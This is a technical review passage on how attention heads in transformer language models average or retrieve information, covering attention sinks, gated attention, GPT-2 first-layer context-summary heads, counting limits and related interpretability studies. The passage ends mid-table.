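Like average entropy, average loss can hide a head that retrieves only occasionally. Suppose a first-layer head averages almost everywhere but selects a specific word at one token in a thousand, and losing this ability raises the loss at those tokens by 3 nats, making the correct token 20 times less likely. The average loss then rises by 0.003 nats and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.06, a change too small to notice on a plot of perplexity by layer.

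More text makes such a small change easier to measure but no larger. If every example required the rare behaviour, the same replacement would raise the loss by the full 3 nats. The agreement tasks that Toneva and Wehbe used come closer to this because each depends on a particular noun, but they were not designed around what any one head does. Ramsauer and colleagues tested equal weights only on Wikipedia text, where a first-layer head with a rare trigger could have passed the test.

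## Sinks, local windows and broad heads in current language models

Most of the evidence for averaging heads comes from BERT and the smallest GPT-2. Larger left-to-right models still tend to spread their attention widely in the first layer or first few layers. In later layers, much of their attention weight goes to a single uninformative token, usually the first, and a large part of the rest goes to nearby words.

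### Why weight collects on the first token

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head can't give zero weight to everything when no token matches its query. Trained models handle this with an attention sink, a token that receives much of a head's weight but adds little to its output. BERT's separator tokens are often sinks. In left-to-right models, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special start token that precedes every text.

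*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how the first token can receive so much attention weight yet add little to a head's output. Its key and value vectors both have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The small value vector keeps the token's contribution small. The key still gets high scores because its direction is close to that of the queries, which works like adding a constant to the token's score.

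The sink also carries no information about the text. In a left-to-right model the first token attends only to itself, so if it is always the same start token, its key and value are the same in every text.

Sinks are more common in larger models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured what share of heads in three Llama 3.1 models give the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. The share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

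### A tenth of a mean

Suppose a head attends to 512 tokens. It puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink whose value is almost zero and spreads the other 0.1 equally over the remaining 511 tokens. Its output is then about a tenth of the mean of those 511 values. The table shows the same calculation for other sink weights.

| Weight on the sink | k90 | Effective number of tokens | Output as a multiple of the mean |
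|---|---|---|---|
| 1/512 (equal weights) | 461 | 512 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 427 | 6.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 385 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| 0.84 | 193 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.10 |

With 60% of its weight on the sink, the head still falls well inside the broadest class defined by Ramsauer and colleagues. With 90% on the sink, it looks like a pure retriever, even though it is neither averaging nor retrieving.

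A short output isn't a problem in itself. If the sink took exactly 90% at every token, the model could make $W_O$ ten times as large and recover the mean. The difficulty is that the sink's share can change from one token to the next. Write $a_0$ for the weight on the sink and $r$ for the weighted average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. If the sink's value is close to zero, then

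$$o \approx (1-a_0)\,r$$

The factor $1-a_0$ scales the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the weight on the sink as an implicit gate that determines how much each head contributes at each token. This scaling does not determine whether $r$ lies near the mean of the other values.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep repeated mixing from making all tokens look alike, which is the risk Dong and colleagues designed MixiT to avoid. Attention to the first token slows the mixing because that token contains nothing from the rest of the text.

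In an experiment on Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected other tokens' vectors much more widely when the start token was removed. Some of the model's attention patterns also became visibly smoother without it. This suggests that heads which normally attend mostly to the sink have only weak preferences among the remaining tokens.

If sinks limit how much attention mixes information between tokens, models trained on longer texts should need them more. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length. Sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and much more common with longer contexts, although the models reached similar losses.

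If this account is right, a deep model can have only a limited number of heads that average over the whole context, since equal weights mix tokens as much as possible. But the experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that sinks let heads put their attention on a token where it has little effect. The smoother patterns seen after removing the start token may also partly reflect a model that no longer works properly. In a small model trained with a fixed start token, leaving that token out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

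Long contexts can also broaden a head that retrieves. In the four-token example at the start, a lead of 4.6 in the scaled score gave "The" 97% of the weight. With the same lead among 1,000 tokens, it would get about 9%. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues (2024) that attention over the whole context cannot stay sharp as texts grow without limit, because the differences between scores are bounded. A head that is broad on a very long text may therefore be a retrieval head whose top score no longer leads by enough to concentrate its attention.

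### Broad mixing before the sinks appear

The closest modern counterpart to the 2020 picture is the Mix-Compress-Refine account of Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They divide a left-to-right model into three phases:

- In the early layers, up to about a fifth of the depth, attention is diffuse and mixes information from many tokens.
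- In the middle layers, sinks largely stop the mixing.
- In the last 15% or so, many heads attend to the current token, the previous token or another narrow target.

Extremely large entries in the start token's residual-stream vector, called massive activations, mark the start of the middle phase. In the six models plotted, this vector becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long within the first few layers, and the share of heads with sinks rises at the same time. An experiment on Llama 3 8B tested whether this growth causes the sinks by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the start token. The start token's vector then stayed about as long as those of other tokens, and no sinks formed at any depth.

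They measure mixing by the average entropy of the attention weights, and report that it falls from about 0.70–0.75 in the early layers to 0.3–0.4 once the sinks appear. Their printed formula is the plain entropy, but 0.7 nats would match an equal spread over only two tokens. The figures make sense if they are fractions of the maximum, $\ln N$. For 512 tokens, 0.7 of the maximum matches an equal spread over about 79 tokens, and 0.35 matches one over about 9. Even on this reading, early attention is broad but far from equal. The figures are also averages over all the heads in a layer, which may include some almost uniform heads and some narrow ones.

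The length of the mixing phase varies by model, and in some models it covers only the first layer. Gemma 7B is an exception because the start token's vector already has a large norm when it enters the first layer, and some early heads attend mainly to the current token.

BERT's attention broadens again in its last layers. Among the models Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare, only Bloom 1.7B also returns to broad mixing at the end. It is also the only one without rotary position information, which they think helps narrow positional heads form. BERT doesn't use rotary position information either, which might explain its broad last layers, but a single model is weak evidence.

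They also found that the amount of early mixing hardly depends on the input. They compared the prompts that produced the strongest and weakest sinks among 20,000 prompts of educational web text. Sink strength in the middle layers differed between the two groups, but the entropy of the early layers was nearly the same. This doesn't show that the attention weights are independent of the input, because a head that always attends equally to ten tokens has the same entropy whichever ten they are.

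### All 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in the single-author preprint *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed every head of Mistral-7B on 102,400 token positions from four novels, in windows of 2,048 tokens. For each head, Oskin measured how much attention weight went to each category of token, such as the previous token or content words far back in the text. Oskin numbers the layers from 0.

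Sinks received about 60% of all attention weight. Their share was 84% at layer 2, but only 35–39% at layers 0 and 13. At layer 2, the start token's residual-stream vector was already 614 times as long as the median token's. This fits the account of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues if Mistral's mixing phase lasts only a layer or two.

Oskin's definition of a sink is wide, though. It includes the start token, the first 64 positions of each window, newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of the weight in a window. A head with equal weights would place about 14% of its weight on those first 64 positions if the measured positions are evenly spaced through the window. The low figure at layer 0 could therefore include some ordinary averaging.

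The median head gave at least 90% of its weight to sinks at only 3.8% of positions, so a high average doesn't mean that most heads are permanently idle. A quarter of the heads reached 90% at more than 22.6% of positions.

The remaining weight is mostly local:

| Target | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| Current token | 7.2% |
| Previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
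| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Repetition, punctuation and other structure | 11.7% |

The first four rows add up to 52.5%. At the thousandth token of a window, equal weights on all non-sink tokens would give these positions only about 7%. The local share was between 48% and 57% in every group of layers, so no group as a whole averages over its full context. A single head still could. Averaging over only nearby tokens would fit these figures much better than averaging over the full context.

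In 208 heads, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back received more weight than any other category. Oskin also reports that heads spread their weight smoothly over distance. This could be windowed averaging, but the census sums weights over many positions, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the BERT histograms of Pascual and colleagues.

Oskin classifies 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse, meaning that no single category dominates. This is not strong evidence that the heads average, because a head that puts all its weight on the previous token at one position and on a distant name at the next would also be classified as diffuse, even though it retrieves only one token each time.

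### First-layer heads and distant function words

A group of heads in layer 0 of Mistral may be the closest match to the broad first-layer heads of the older models. They give more weight than any other heads to function words, such as articles and commas, that are at least 65 tokens back. Oskin thinks these words, much like a sink, take up spare attention weight and supply no information needed at the current token.

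To test this, Oskin built a prediction rule from the 16 heads that attend most to these words. The rule finds the current token in the stretch of text the heads attend to and copies whatever followed it there. Adding the rule to a simple predictor based on words alone raised agreement with Mistral's top prediction by 0.14 percentage points in one half of the data and 0.06 in the other. Every control rule that did not use attention did better.

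But this test only detects copying. A head that pooled a whole page to indicate its topic would do just as badly.

The structure of the first layer gives another reason to doubt that these heads pass much information about the text to later layers. With rotary position embeddings, a token's value vector in layer 0 depends only on which token it is, so all commas share one value vector and all instances of "the" share another. A head that attends mainly to function words therefore outputs a mixture of a few fixed vectors, in proportions that probably vary little between ordinary passages of prose. Its output could be nearly constant even if its attention weights are broad.

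In Mistral heads at layers 0 and 8, Oskin also took the weight that a head gives to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. This did more damage than removing the head, so a local average is not a harmless substitute for a sink in these heads. The equal-weights experiment on BERT did not include a comparison with removal.

Part of the damage may reflect how much each change alters the output. If a head has 84% of its weight on a sink with a value near zero, removing the head takes away 16% of an average, while spreading the sink weight adds 84% of one. This explanation works less well at layer 0, where sinks take less than 40% of the weight on average, unless the heads in the test had unusually strong sinks. The test replaces only the weight on sinks, so it doesn't show whether the rest of a head's weight forms an average that the model uses.

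### The heads that read far back

The clearest retrieval in the census happens in the middle of the model. Oskin searched for heads whose attention to distant content helps predict the next token. For each head, a rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that the head attends to and predicts the token that followed it. Oskin chose the best 16 heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads were among the best 16 both times, all in layers 15 to 22.

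These reader heads raised agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the most recent occurrence raised it by 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best text-only method for choosing an occurrence raised it by just under 1 point. The heads therefore select better occurrences than simple rules do. In one example, they help complete "to pay the" with "coach" by attending to "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene.

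One head in layer 18 shows how specific this selection can be. When the current word has appeared before, the head gives the token that followed it about 21 times the attention it gives on average to tokens at that distance. The factor is 176 when the last two tokens both match the earlier text.

Other reader heads use only a small part of their weight for retrieval. A head in layer 22 gives about 4% of its weight to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Common measures of breadth could easily miss retrieval on this scale. If a head gives one token 4% and spreads the rest equally over 999 others, its k90 is 896, compared with 900 for equal weights.

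Oskin did not ablate any of these heads, so the results show what their attention predicts, not whether Mistral performs worse without them. The data are all prose, and heads might divide their weight differently on code and tables, which contain more exact repetition. Mistral-7B can process 32,768 tokens, so windows of 2,048 cover only a sixteenth of its range.

### Heads that are idle on most inputs

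Some heads attend mostly to the sink on many texts but become active on certain texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call these dormant heads, following Guo and colleagues (2024), and found them mainly in the middle and late layers.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested how much such heads matter by removing single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a head with a strong sink hardly changed accuracy. Removing a head with a weak sink had more varied effects, including some clear drops in accuracy.

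Removing many sink heads at once shows that they have some use. When Sok and colleagues removed the 12.5% of heads with the strongest sinks from Qwen3-4B, the model's average on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 64.9% to 64.3%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. One possible reason is that some of these heads become active in mathematical reasoning. Another is that small errors can accumulate over a long written solution, but not in a multiple-choice answer. Gemma-3-12B's score on the same problems fell much less, from 71.5% to 66.7%.

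Early heads in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, by contrast, had weak sinks, yet removing any single head also made little difference to MMLU scores. Broad heads that all supply nearly the same average would produce this result, but so would any other kind of redundancy. The early layers as a whole are certainly needed, since removing four of them from Gemma-3-4B, while keeping the first, raised perplexity from about 10 to more than 50,000. Removing a layer also removes its MLP, so we can't tell from this how much of the damage comes from losing attention.

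Each head's overall contribution is fairly stable on ordinary text. For each of their 67 models, Maiorca and colleagues also calculated each head's share of the total length-weighted attention. The ranking of heads by this share on one document had an average correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the model's other documents. We can infer little from this about which tokens a head attends to.

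### Specific retrieval in the early layers

Other studies have found retrieval in the layers where averaging is supposed to be most common. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool Anthropic built for examining attention heads. They applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5 and found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, matching exact repeats of a token, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages or between rhyming words.

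An induction head normally relies on a previous-token head in a lower layer, so the usual kind can't be in the first layer. The finding is therefore evidence against a general claim that low layers average, but not against averaging in the first layer.

Barbero and colleagues describe a selective head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise, it attends to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head adds a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. On text with few apostrophes, the head would look permanently idle.

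Luger and colleagues also examined an early-layer head that other researchers had studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary data it did three unrelated things. It attended from one newline to an earlier one, linked the fragments of long words, and linked the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986. They had not seen this limit in the example texts or in their analysis of individual cases.

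None of this shows how common averaging is. HeadVis users typically pick heads with extreme scores on some measure and look at the examples where those heads attend most strongly, which makes selective heads easier to find than broad ones. Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of heads in detail and did not count the broad ones.

Luger and colleagues' results also complicate the treatment of function words in the Mistral census. One head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector of that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. In higher layers, a head that attends to an article can therefore be retrieving specific information that another head stored there. This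 can't happen in layer 0, where no earlier head has written anything, so Oskin's reading of function words is safest for the layer-0 heads.

### Broad heads in models without sinks

Some newer models let a head reduce its output without a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate after the attention step:

$$o' = g \odot o, \qquad g = \text{sigmoid}(W_G x)$$

Here $x$ is the current token's vector as it enters the attention layer, and $W_G$ is a learned matrix. Each entry of $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the matching entry of the output. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing when the entries of $g$ are near 0, whatever its attention weights are.

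According to the summary in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a separate gate for each head reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, while one gate shared by all heads reduced it only to 30.1%. This difference would be expected if sinks exist to silence individual heads, because a shared gate can't close one head and leave the others open.

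Gating does not seem to hurt performance. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, Su (2026) trained models of about 450 million parameters and measured a perplexity of 14.64 with gates and 14.79 without.

Gated models also weaken the claim that massive activations cause sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that placing a gate on the values removes the massive activations but leaves the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed experimentally that Llama 3 8B needs massive activations to form its sinks, but other models can evidently form sinks without them.

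Attention sinks can persist even when a head has somewhere else to put unneeded weight. OpenAI's GPT OSS models give each head a learned extra term in the softmax, which absorbs weight without adding a value to the head's output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on the first token in the middle layers. They suspect that the model uses the first token to add a constant vector, which the extra term can't provide.

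A fall in the first token's share does not show which tokens gained the weight. If all the other tokens gained in proportion to their existing weights, a drop from 46.7% to 4.8% would multiply each of those weights by about 1.8 and leave the relative breadth of $r$ unchanged. That breadth, which a sink partly hides in an ordinary model, would then be directly visible in the attention weights.

Breadth is weaker evidence of averaging in a gated model. In an ordinary model, an idle head is usually recognizable by its weight on the sink. In a gated model, a head can spread its weight evenly over the whole text while its gate is almost closed. The training signal for its queries and keys also passes through the gate, so if the gate is nearly always closed, training does little to change the nearly equal weights the head started with. Such a head would have a very high k90 and an attention output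 close to the value mean, but would add almost nothing to the residual stream.

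## What a model does with pooled context

A broad head is useful only if later layers can extract useful information from its average. In theory, an average over the context is enough to compare how often different words occur, and with a little extra information it also gives exact counts. The most detailed account of this kind of averaging in a trained language model is of GPT-2 small. Six heads in its first layer average over roughly the last hundred tokens, and neurons in that layer's MLP respond differently depending on the kind of text those tokens come from.

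### What an average keeps

Suppose each word's value vector is one-hot, with a 1 in that word's own dimension and 0 in all the others. A head that weights all tokens equally then outputs the frequency of each word. If "river" accounts for 3 of 12 tokens, its entry in the mean is 0.25.

The entry would also be 0.25 for 6 of 24 tokens, because the mean keeps proportions but not counts. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves this for models that have no position information and let every token attend to every other. In such a model, the sequences "10" and "1100" get the same representation.

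A left-to-right model can still recover word counts from the average if every text begins with a start token. The start token occurs once, so equal weights give it an entry of $1/N$. Dividing a word's entry by $1/N$ gives the word's count. For "10" after a start token, the entries for "1" and the start token are both 1/3, so the count is one. For "1100", they are 2/5 and 1/5, so the count is two.

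Comparing counts doesn't require $N$. To compute whether a text has more b's than a's, a later layer only has to compare two entries of the mean. Detecting a topic or a language works similarly. If "goal", "striker" and "referee" are all more frequent than usual, the text is probably about football, however long it is.

The mean doesn't record word order or, as the key-value example showed, which words went together. Each token also contributes less as the context grows. A word that occurs once has an entry of 0.083 in the mean of 12 tokens and 0.001 in the mean of 1,000. The mean is therefore best suited to properties that many tokens share.

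### Counting with equal weights

Theorists treat attention with equal weights as a basic operation of transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, list counting, majority votes, matching parentheses and sorting among its uses. They study a logic whose sentences can state that at least half the positions in a text meet some condition. They prove that any transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the context length is equivalent to a sentence in this logic. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) notes that equal weights naturally simulate the counting terms of a logic. These results concern what a transformer could compute, and don't show that trained heads compute these things.

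Numerical precision limits how many tokens a head can weight equally, because the weight on each of $N$ tokens is $1/N$, which eventually becomes too small to represent. Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas give a limit of about 10⁴⁰ tokens for the 16-bit format bfloat16 (though their paper prints 10⁴²), about 67 million for ordinary 16-bit numbers and 2,048 for an 8-bit format.

Similar counts become hard to tell apart much sooner. A bfloat16 number has eight significant binary digits, so 1,000/4,096 and 1,001/4,096 round to the same value. A mean stored in this format can still show that a word makes up about a quarter of the text, but not whether it occurred 1,000 or 1,001 times.

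Vocabulary size also matters. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study when a transformer can report how often the current token has occurred. If the token vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, one head with equal weights can build a histogram of the context, and the MLP can read off the current token's entry. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, the token vectors must overlap, and for some texts of $n$ tokens the histogram's error is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.

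Real language models are far beyond that threshold. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, and each head works in 64. In small transformers trained from scratch, Yehudai and colleagues found that counting accuracy fell when the vocabulary outgrew the dimension. Pretrained Gemini and Gemma models counted well when the text used only two symbols and got worse as the number of different symbols grew.

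A model that counts well does not necessarily have a head that averages. In another solution that Yehudai and colleagues analyse, a head selects by matching, giving high weight only to tokens identical to the current one. This solution needs many fewer dimensions than the histogram, but its MLP must grow in proportion to the context length.

Overlapping vectors are a bigger problem for exact counts than for topics, as a rough calculation shows. If 100 tokens have value vectors of length 1 in random directions in 64 dimensions, any two of these vectors typically have a dot product of about 1/8 in magnitude. A readout for one word from the sum of all 100 vectors therefore picks up noise of about $\sqrt{100}/8 = 1.25$ from the other words, more than the 1 it gets from a single occurrence. If 20 of the 100 tokens have a component of 0.5 in a direction that represents football, they add a total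 of 10 to the sum along that direction, about eight times the noise.

### Separating position from content in GPT-2

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) works out how the first layer of GPT-2 small builds this kind of summary. The paper has one author and developed from online forum posts.

The analysis first splits each key into a part that depends on the token's position and a part that depends on which token it is. The split is approximate because the model rescales each vector before it reaches the attention heads, which mixes position with content. In 100 web texts, the approximation typically moved 5% of the total attention weight to other tokens.

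Fix the current token and its position $n$. Because the score of token $i$ is now a sum of two parts, its exponential is a product of two factors, and the attention weight becomes

$$a_i \approx \frac{\pi_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, f(x_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. The position factors $\pi_i$ add up to one and are the weights the head would use if all the tokens were identical. Gibson calls them the head's positional kernel. The content factor $f(x_i)$ raises or lowers the weight of particular tokens. Two tokens with the same position factor get different weights only if their content factors differ.

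Each first-layer head has a positional kernel that favours nearby tokens, decays slowly with distance or is nearly flat. Most kernels depend mainly on the distance between the current token and the attended token, and only weakly on what the current token is.

### Why the denominator is nearly constant

The denominator in the formula complicates the analysis because it depends on every token in the context, so adding one token changes the weight of all the others. If the denominator were constant, each token would contribute the same vector regardless of the tokens around it, and the head's output would be the sum of those vectors.

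The denominator is itself an average of the content factors, weighted by position. If the tokens are independent draws from one distribution, its variance is

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_j \pi_j f(x_j)\Big) = \text{Var}(f)\sum_j \pi_j^2$$

The sum of the squared kernel weights is one divided by the effective number of tokens in the kernel. The standard deviation of the denominator is therefore 10% of the standard deviation of $f$ for a kernel with an effective number of 100, and 45% for a head that covers only five tokens. Heads with wide kernels and weak preferences among words should therefore have stable denominators.

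Real tokens aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators. Within a text they were fairly stable from position to position, and their typical value was similar across 1,000 web texts. They varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8, because these heads weight very common words such as "the" and "of" differently from other words. Program code contains few such words, and its denominators were unusual in heads 6 and 8.

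### Six heads, one summary

Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 all have slowly decaying kernels of similar shape. Gibson replaces the six kernels with a single one and treats each head's denominator $D_h$ as a constant, measured on one calibration text. The joint output of the six heads is then

$$\sum_h W_O^h\, o_h \approx \sum_i \pi_i\, u(x_i), \qquad u(t) = \sum_h \frac{f_h(t)}{D_h}\, W_O^h\, v_h(t)$$

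Each word $t$ in the vocabulary has one fixed vector $u(t)$, and the six heads add these vectors up with weights that fall with distance. The sum is a decaying bag of tokens, which depends on which words occurred and roughly how long ago, but not on how they were combined. Clark and colleagues inferred a similar "bag-of-vectors" in BERT from the breadth of the attention weights. For GPT-2, the formula also gives each word's contribution.

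The weights fall roughly exponentially over about 50 tokens. If the weight of a token $k$ positions back is proportional to $e^{-k/50}$, then in a long text the effective number of tokens is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k e^{-k/50}\right)^2}{\sum_k e^{-2k/50}} \approx \frac{50^2}{25} = 100$$

The last 50 tokens get 63% of the head's attention weight and the last 150 get 95%. This is windowed averaging, and the window stays the same size as the text grows. In a 512-token text with unrelated values, the head's output would differ from the mean of the whole context by about twice the size of the text-specific part of that mean.

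Window size also affects how k90 classifies these heads. With these weights, k90 is about 115, which puts a head in Ramsauer and colleagues' class II for a text of 512 tokens but in class III for one of 1,024, although the head does the same thing in both.

Even within the window, the content factors give some words more weight than others, so the summary isn't a plain mean of the values. These heads do pool their context, but the analysis does not show how close any of them comes to that mean.

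### Neurons that read the summary

An MLP neuron multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a corresponding input weight and adds up the results. Applying these weights to $u(t)$ gives one number for each word in the vocabulary, which measures how strongly that word pushes the neuron towards or away from firing. Computing these numbers requires only the model's parameters and the calibration text, without searching a large collection of texts for examples that activate the neuron.

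Gibson looked for neurons on which at least 20 words had a strong effect, and found hundreds in the first layer that respond to recognisable properties of the surrounding text. Neuron 704 responds to British and other Commonwealth English. "UK", "favour", "Labour" and "centre" raise its activation, while "favor", "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so it can't be an artefact of that text. Neuron 300 also responds to British English, 1710 to religious texts, 508 to astronomy and 1498 to program code.

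Such a neuron works much like a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. A single "colour" in an American article has little effect, but several British spellings within a hundred tokens can activate the neuron.

To check the approximation, Gibson replaced the token at each position with "the", ran the model and computed the six heads' true contribution to each neuron's input. Over 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between predicted and true contributions was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. A correlation of 0.95 by itself would leave about 10% unexplained, so some of the error is probably a systematic offset. For example, the approximation consistently underestimates the contribution to neuron 1710 in the Bible, which has an unusual share of very common words.

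Predictions for single positions are less reliable. In an earlier version of the analysis, the predicted activations of neuron 1710 had noise of about ±0.5, although they mostly matched where the neuron fires in the model.

This is good evidence that later components respond to pooled context. The heads' output enters each neuron's input almost linearly, so a large contribution changes the neuron's activation. But the analysis doesn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on these neurons, since Gibson did not test how removing the heads or the neurons changes the loss.

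It also covers just one small model and treats the current token as "the" throughout. The content factors can depend on the current token, so the summary might look different if that token were a name or a number. The method doesn't extend easily to models with rotary position information, such as Llama and Mistral. In those models, a head could favour one word over another at some distances and reverse the preference at others. Gibson briefly examined some of these models and could not rule that out.

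### Retrieval in the same layer

The other first-layer heads of GPT-2 small do different work.

| Heads | Where the attention goes | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 | decays over about 50 tokens | summary of recent text |
| 10 | similar, but favours copies of the current token | summary and duplicate detection |
| 3, 4, 7 | mostly the last five tokens | recognising familiar word sequences |
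| 1, 5 | copies of the current token | duplicate detection |
| 11 | similar to the first group | unclear |

*Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three heads in this layer that show duplicate-token behaviour. Head 1 gives more weight to nearby copies, while head 5 gives copies similar weight at any distance. A head like head 5 can have an almost flat positional kernel and still select specific tokens, because its content factor is much larger for copies of the current token than for other tokens.

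Head 10 spreads its attention fairly evenly over tokens that differ from the current one, but gives extra weight to earlier copies of the current token. This happens often because repeated words are common. The tests with "the" as the current token can't separate averaging from attending to copies, because almost every stretch of English contains an earlier "the". At a name that occurs for the first time, the head may behave much more like the other five.

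Heads 3, 4 and 7 are part of detokenization, the process by which a model combines the fragments of a word or phrase into one representation. Busigin and Pinter studied this process in Llama 2 7B in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026). They took words that the model normally reads as a single token and split each into two fragments, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They then compared the vector at the second fragment, late in the model, with the vector for the intact word.

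Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one that ends in the same fragment, such as "po" + "or" with "err" + "or". They copied the attention output at the second fragment from the successful run into the failed one. In the model's second layer, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful reconstruction of the first word. Three heads produced most of the effect. In ordinary two-word sequences, where the model has nothing to assemble, a similar replacement closed only 6% of the gap.

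The attention output carries information about a particular token, the first fragment, which the MLP then combines with the second fragment. This doesn't prove that the heads attend narrowly, because most of the test inputs contained only a start token and two fragments. A head that weighted all three equally would still have passed on a third of the first fragment's value. Copying the attention weights between runs had almost no effect, which is consistent with weights that depend mainly on position.

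In a long text, however, an average over hundreds of tokens would dilute the first fragment too much to identify it, so heads that assemble words have to favour nearby tokens. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of work between attention and MLP in twelve models from eight families, always within the first 6–30% of the layers. So the low layers of current models do work that requires particular tokens, even if averaging also happens there.

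### Counting characters in Claude Haiku 3.5

The closest case in a larger model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examines how Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, but its input doesn't give this number directly because tokens vary in length.

Several first-layer heads estimate the count together. Each head attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens, and the newline's share falls as the line gets longer. The newline serves as a fixed reference, like the start token in the example of "10" and "1100".

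The values supply the rest of the estimate. While a head attends to the newline, it adds a vector that stands for a short line. Once the newline is outside its window, it adds one that stands for a longer line, based on about four characters per token. It also corrects for whether the tokens in the window are longer or shorter than average, which is a small example of pooling. The heads switch from the newline to the window at different points in the line, so their sum gives a much finer estimate than any single head. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

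Later parts of the model compare the count with the line width and the length of the next word, and raise the probability of a newline if the word won't fit.

The same work shows that unusual text can disrupt newline prediction. Some heads that help to measure a line normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", a string that marks the start of a section in listings of code changes and rarely occurs in prose. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive were code symbols.

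### Is there a causal test in larger models?

Models represent some properties of the whole context in a form that affects their output. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found the direction in each layer that best separates two languages in the residual streams of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Adding a multiple of that direction while the model runs can change the language of its answer. When a large multiple towards Chinese was added at layer 18 of Qwen, 99% of the characters in its answers to English prompts were Chinese, compared with 3% for random vectors of the same length.

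Qwen's answers to Chinese prompts were normally 89% Chinese characters. That share didn't change when Srivastav removed the direction in an early or middle layer, but it fell to 18% when he removed it in the last layer.

If a pooled summary in the low layers were the only source of the language signal, removing the direction early should have had an effect. Removing it might have no effect if the signal is also encoded in other directions, or if later layers recover it from the tokens. Language is also an imperfect test of pooling, because a single Chinese character is enough to identify Chinese. Distinguishing British from American English would be a better test, since most words belong to both.

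No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced such a feature in a larger language model back to averaging heads and then removed the heads' output to see whether the feature disappeared.

### Adding an average to image models

Image models give more direct evidence that an equal average can be useful. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention* (2022) reports that attention in these models is often broad, with an average entropy of up to 4.4 nats over 197 tokens. Attention spread equally over about 81 tokens would have the same entropy.

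The researchers added a step that supplies the average directly. After the MLP in each layer, they replaced every token's vector $x_i$ with

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\right)$$

They trained models of three sizes with and without this step, which adds no parameters. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on ImageNet, a standard image classification test.

| Model | Original | Average added in every layer | Average added in upper layers only |
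|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 72.2 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
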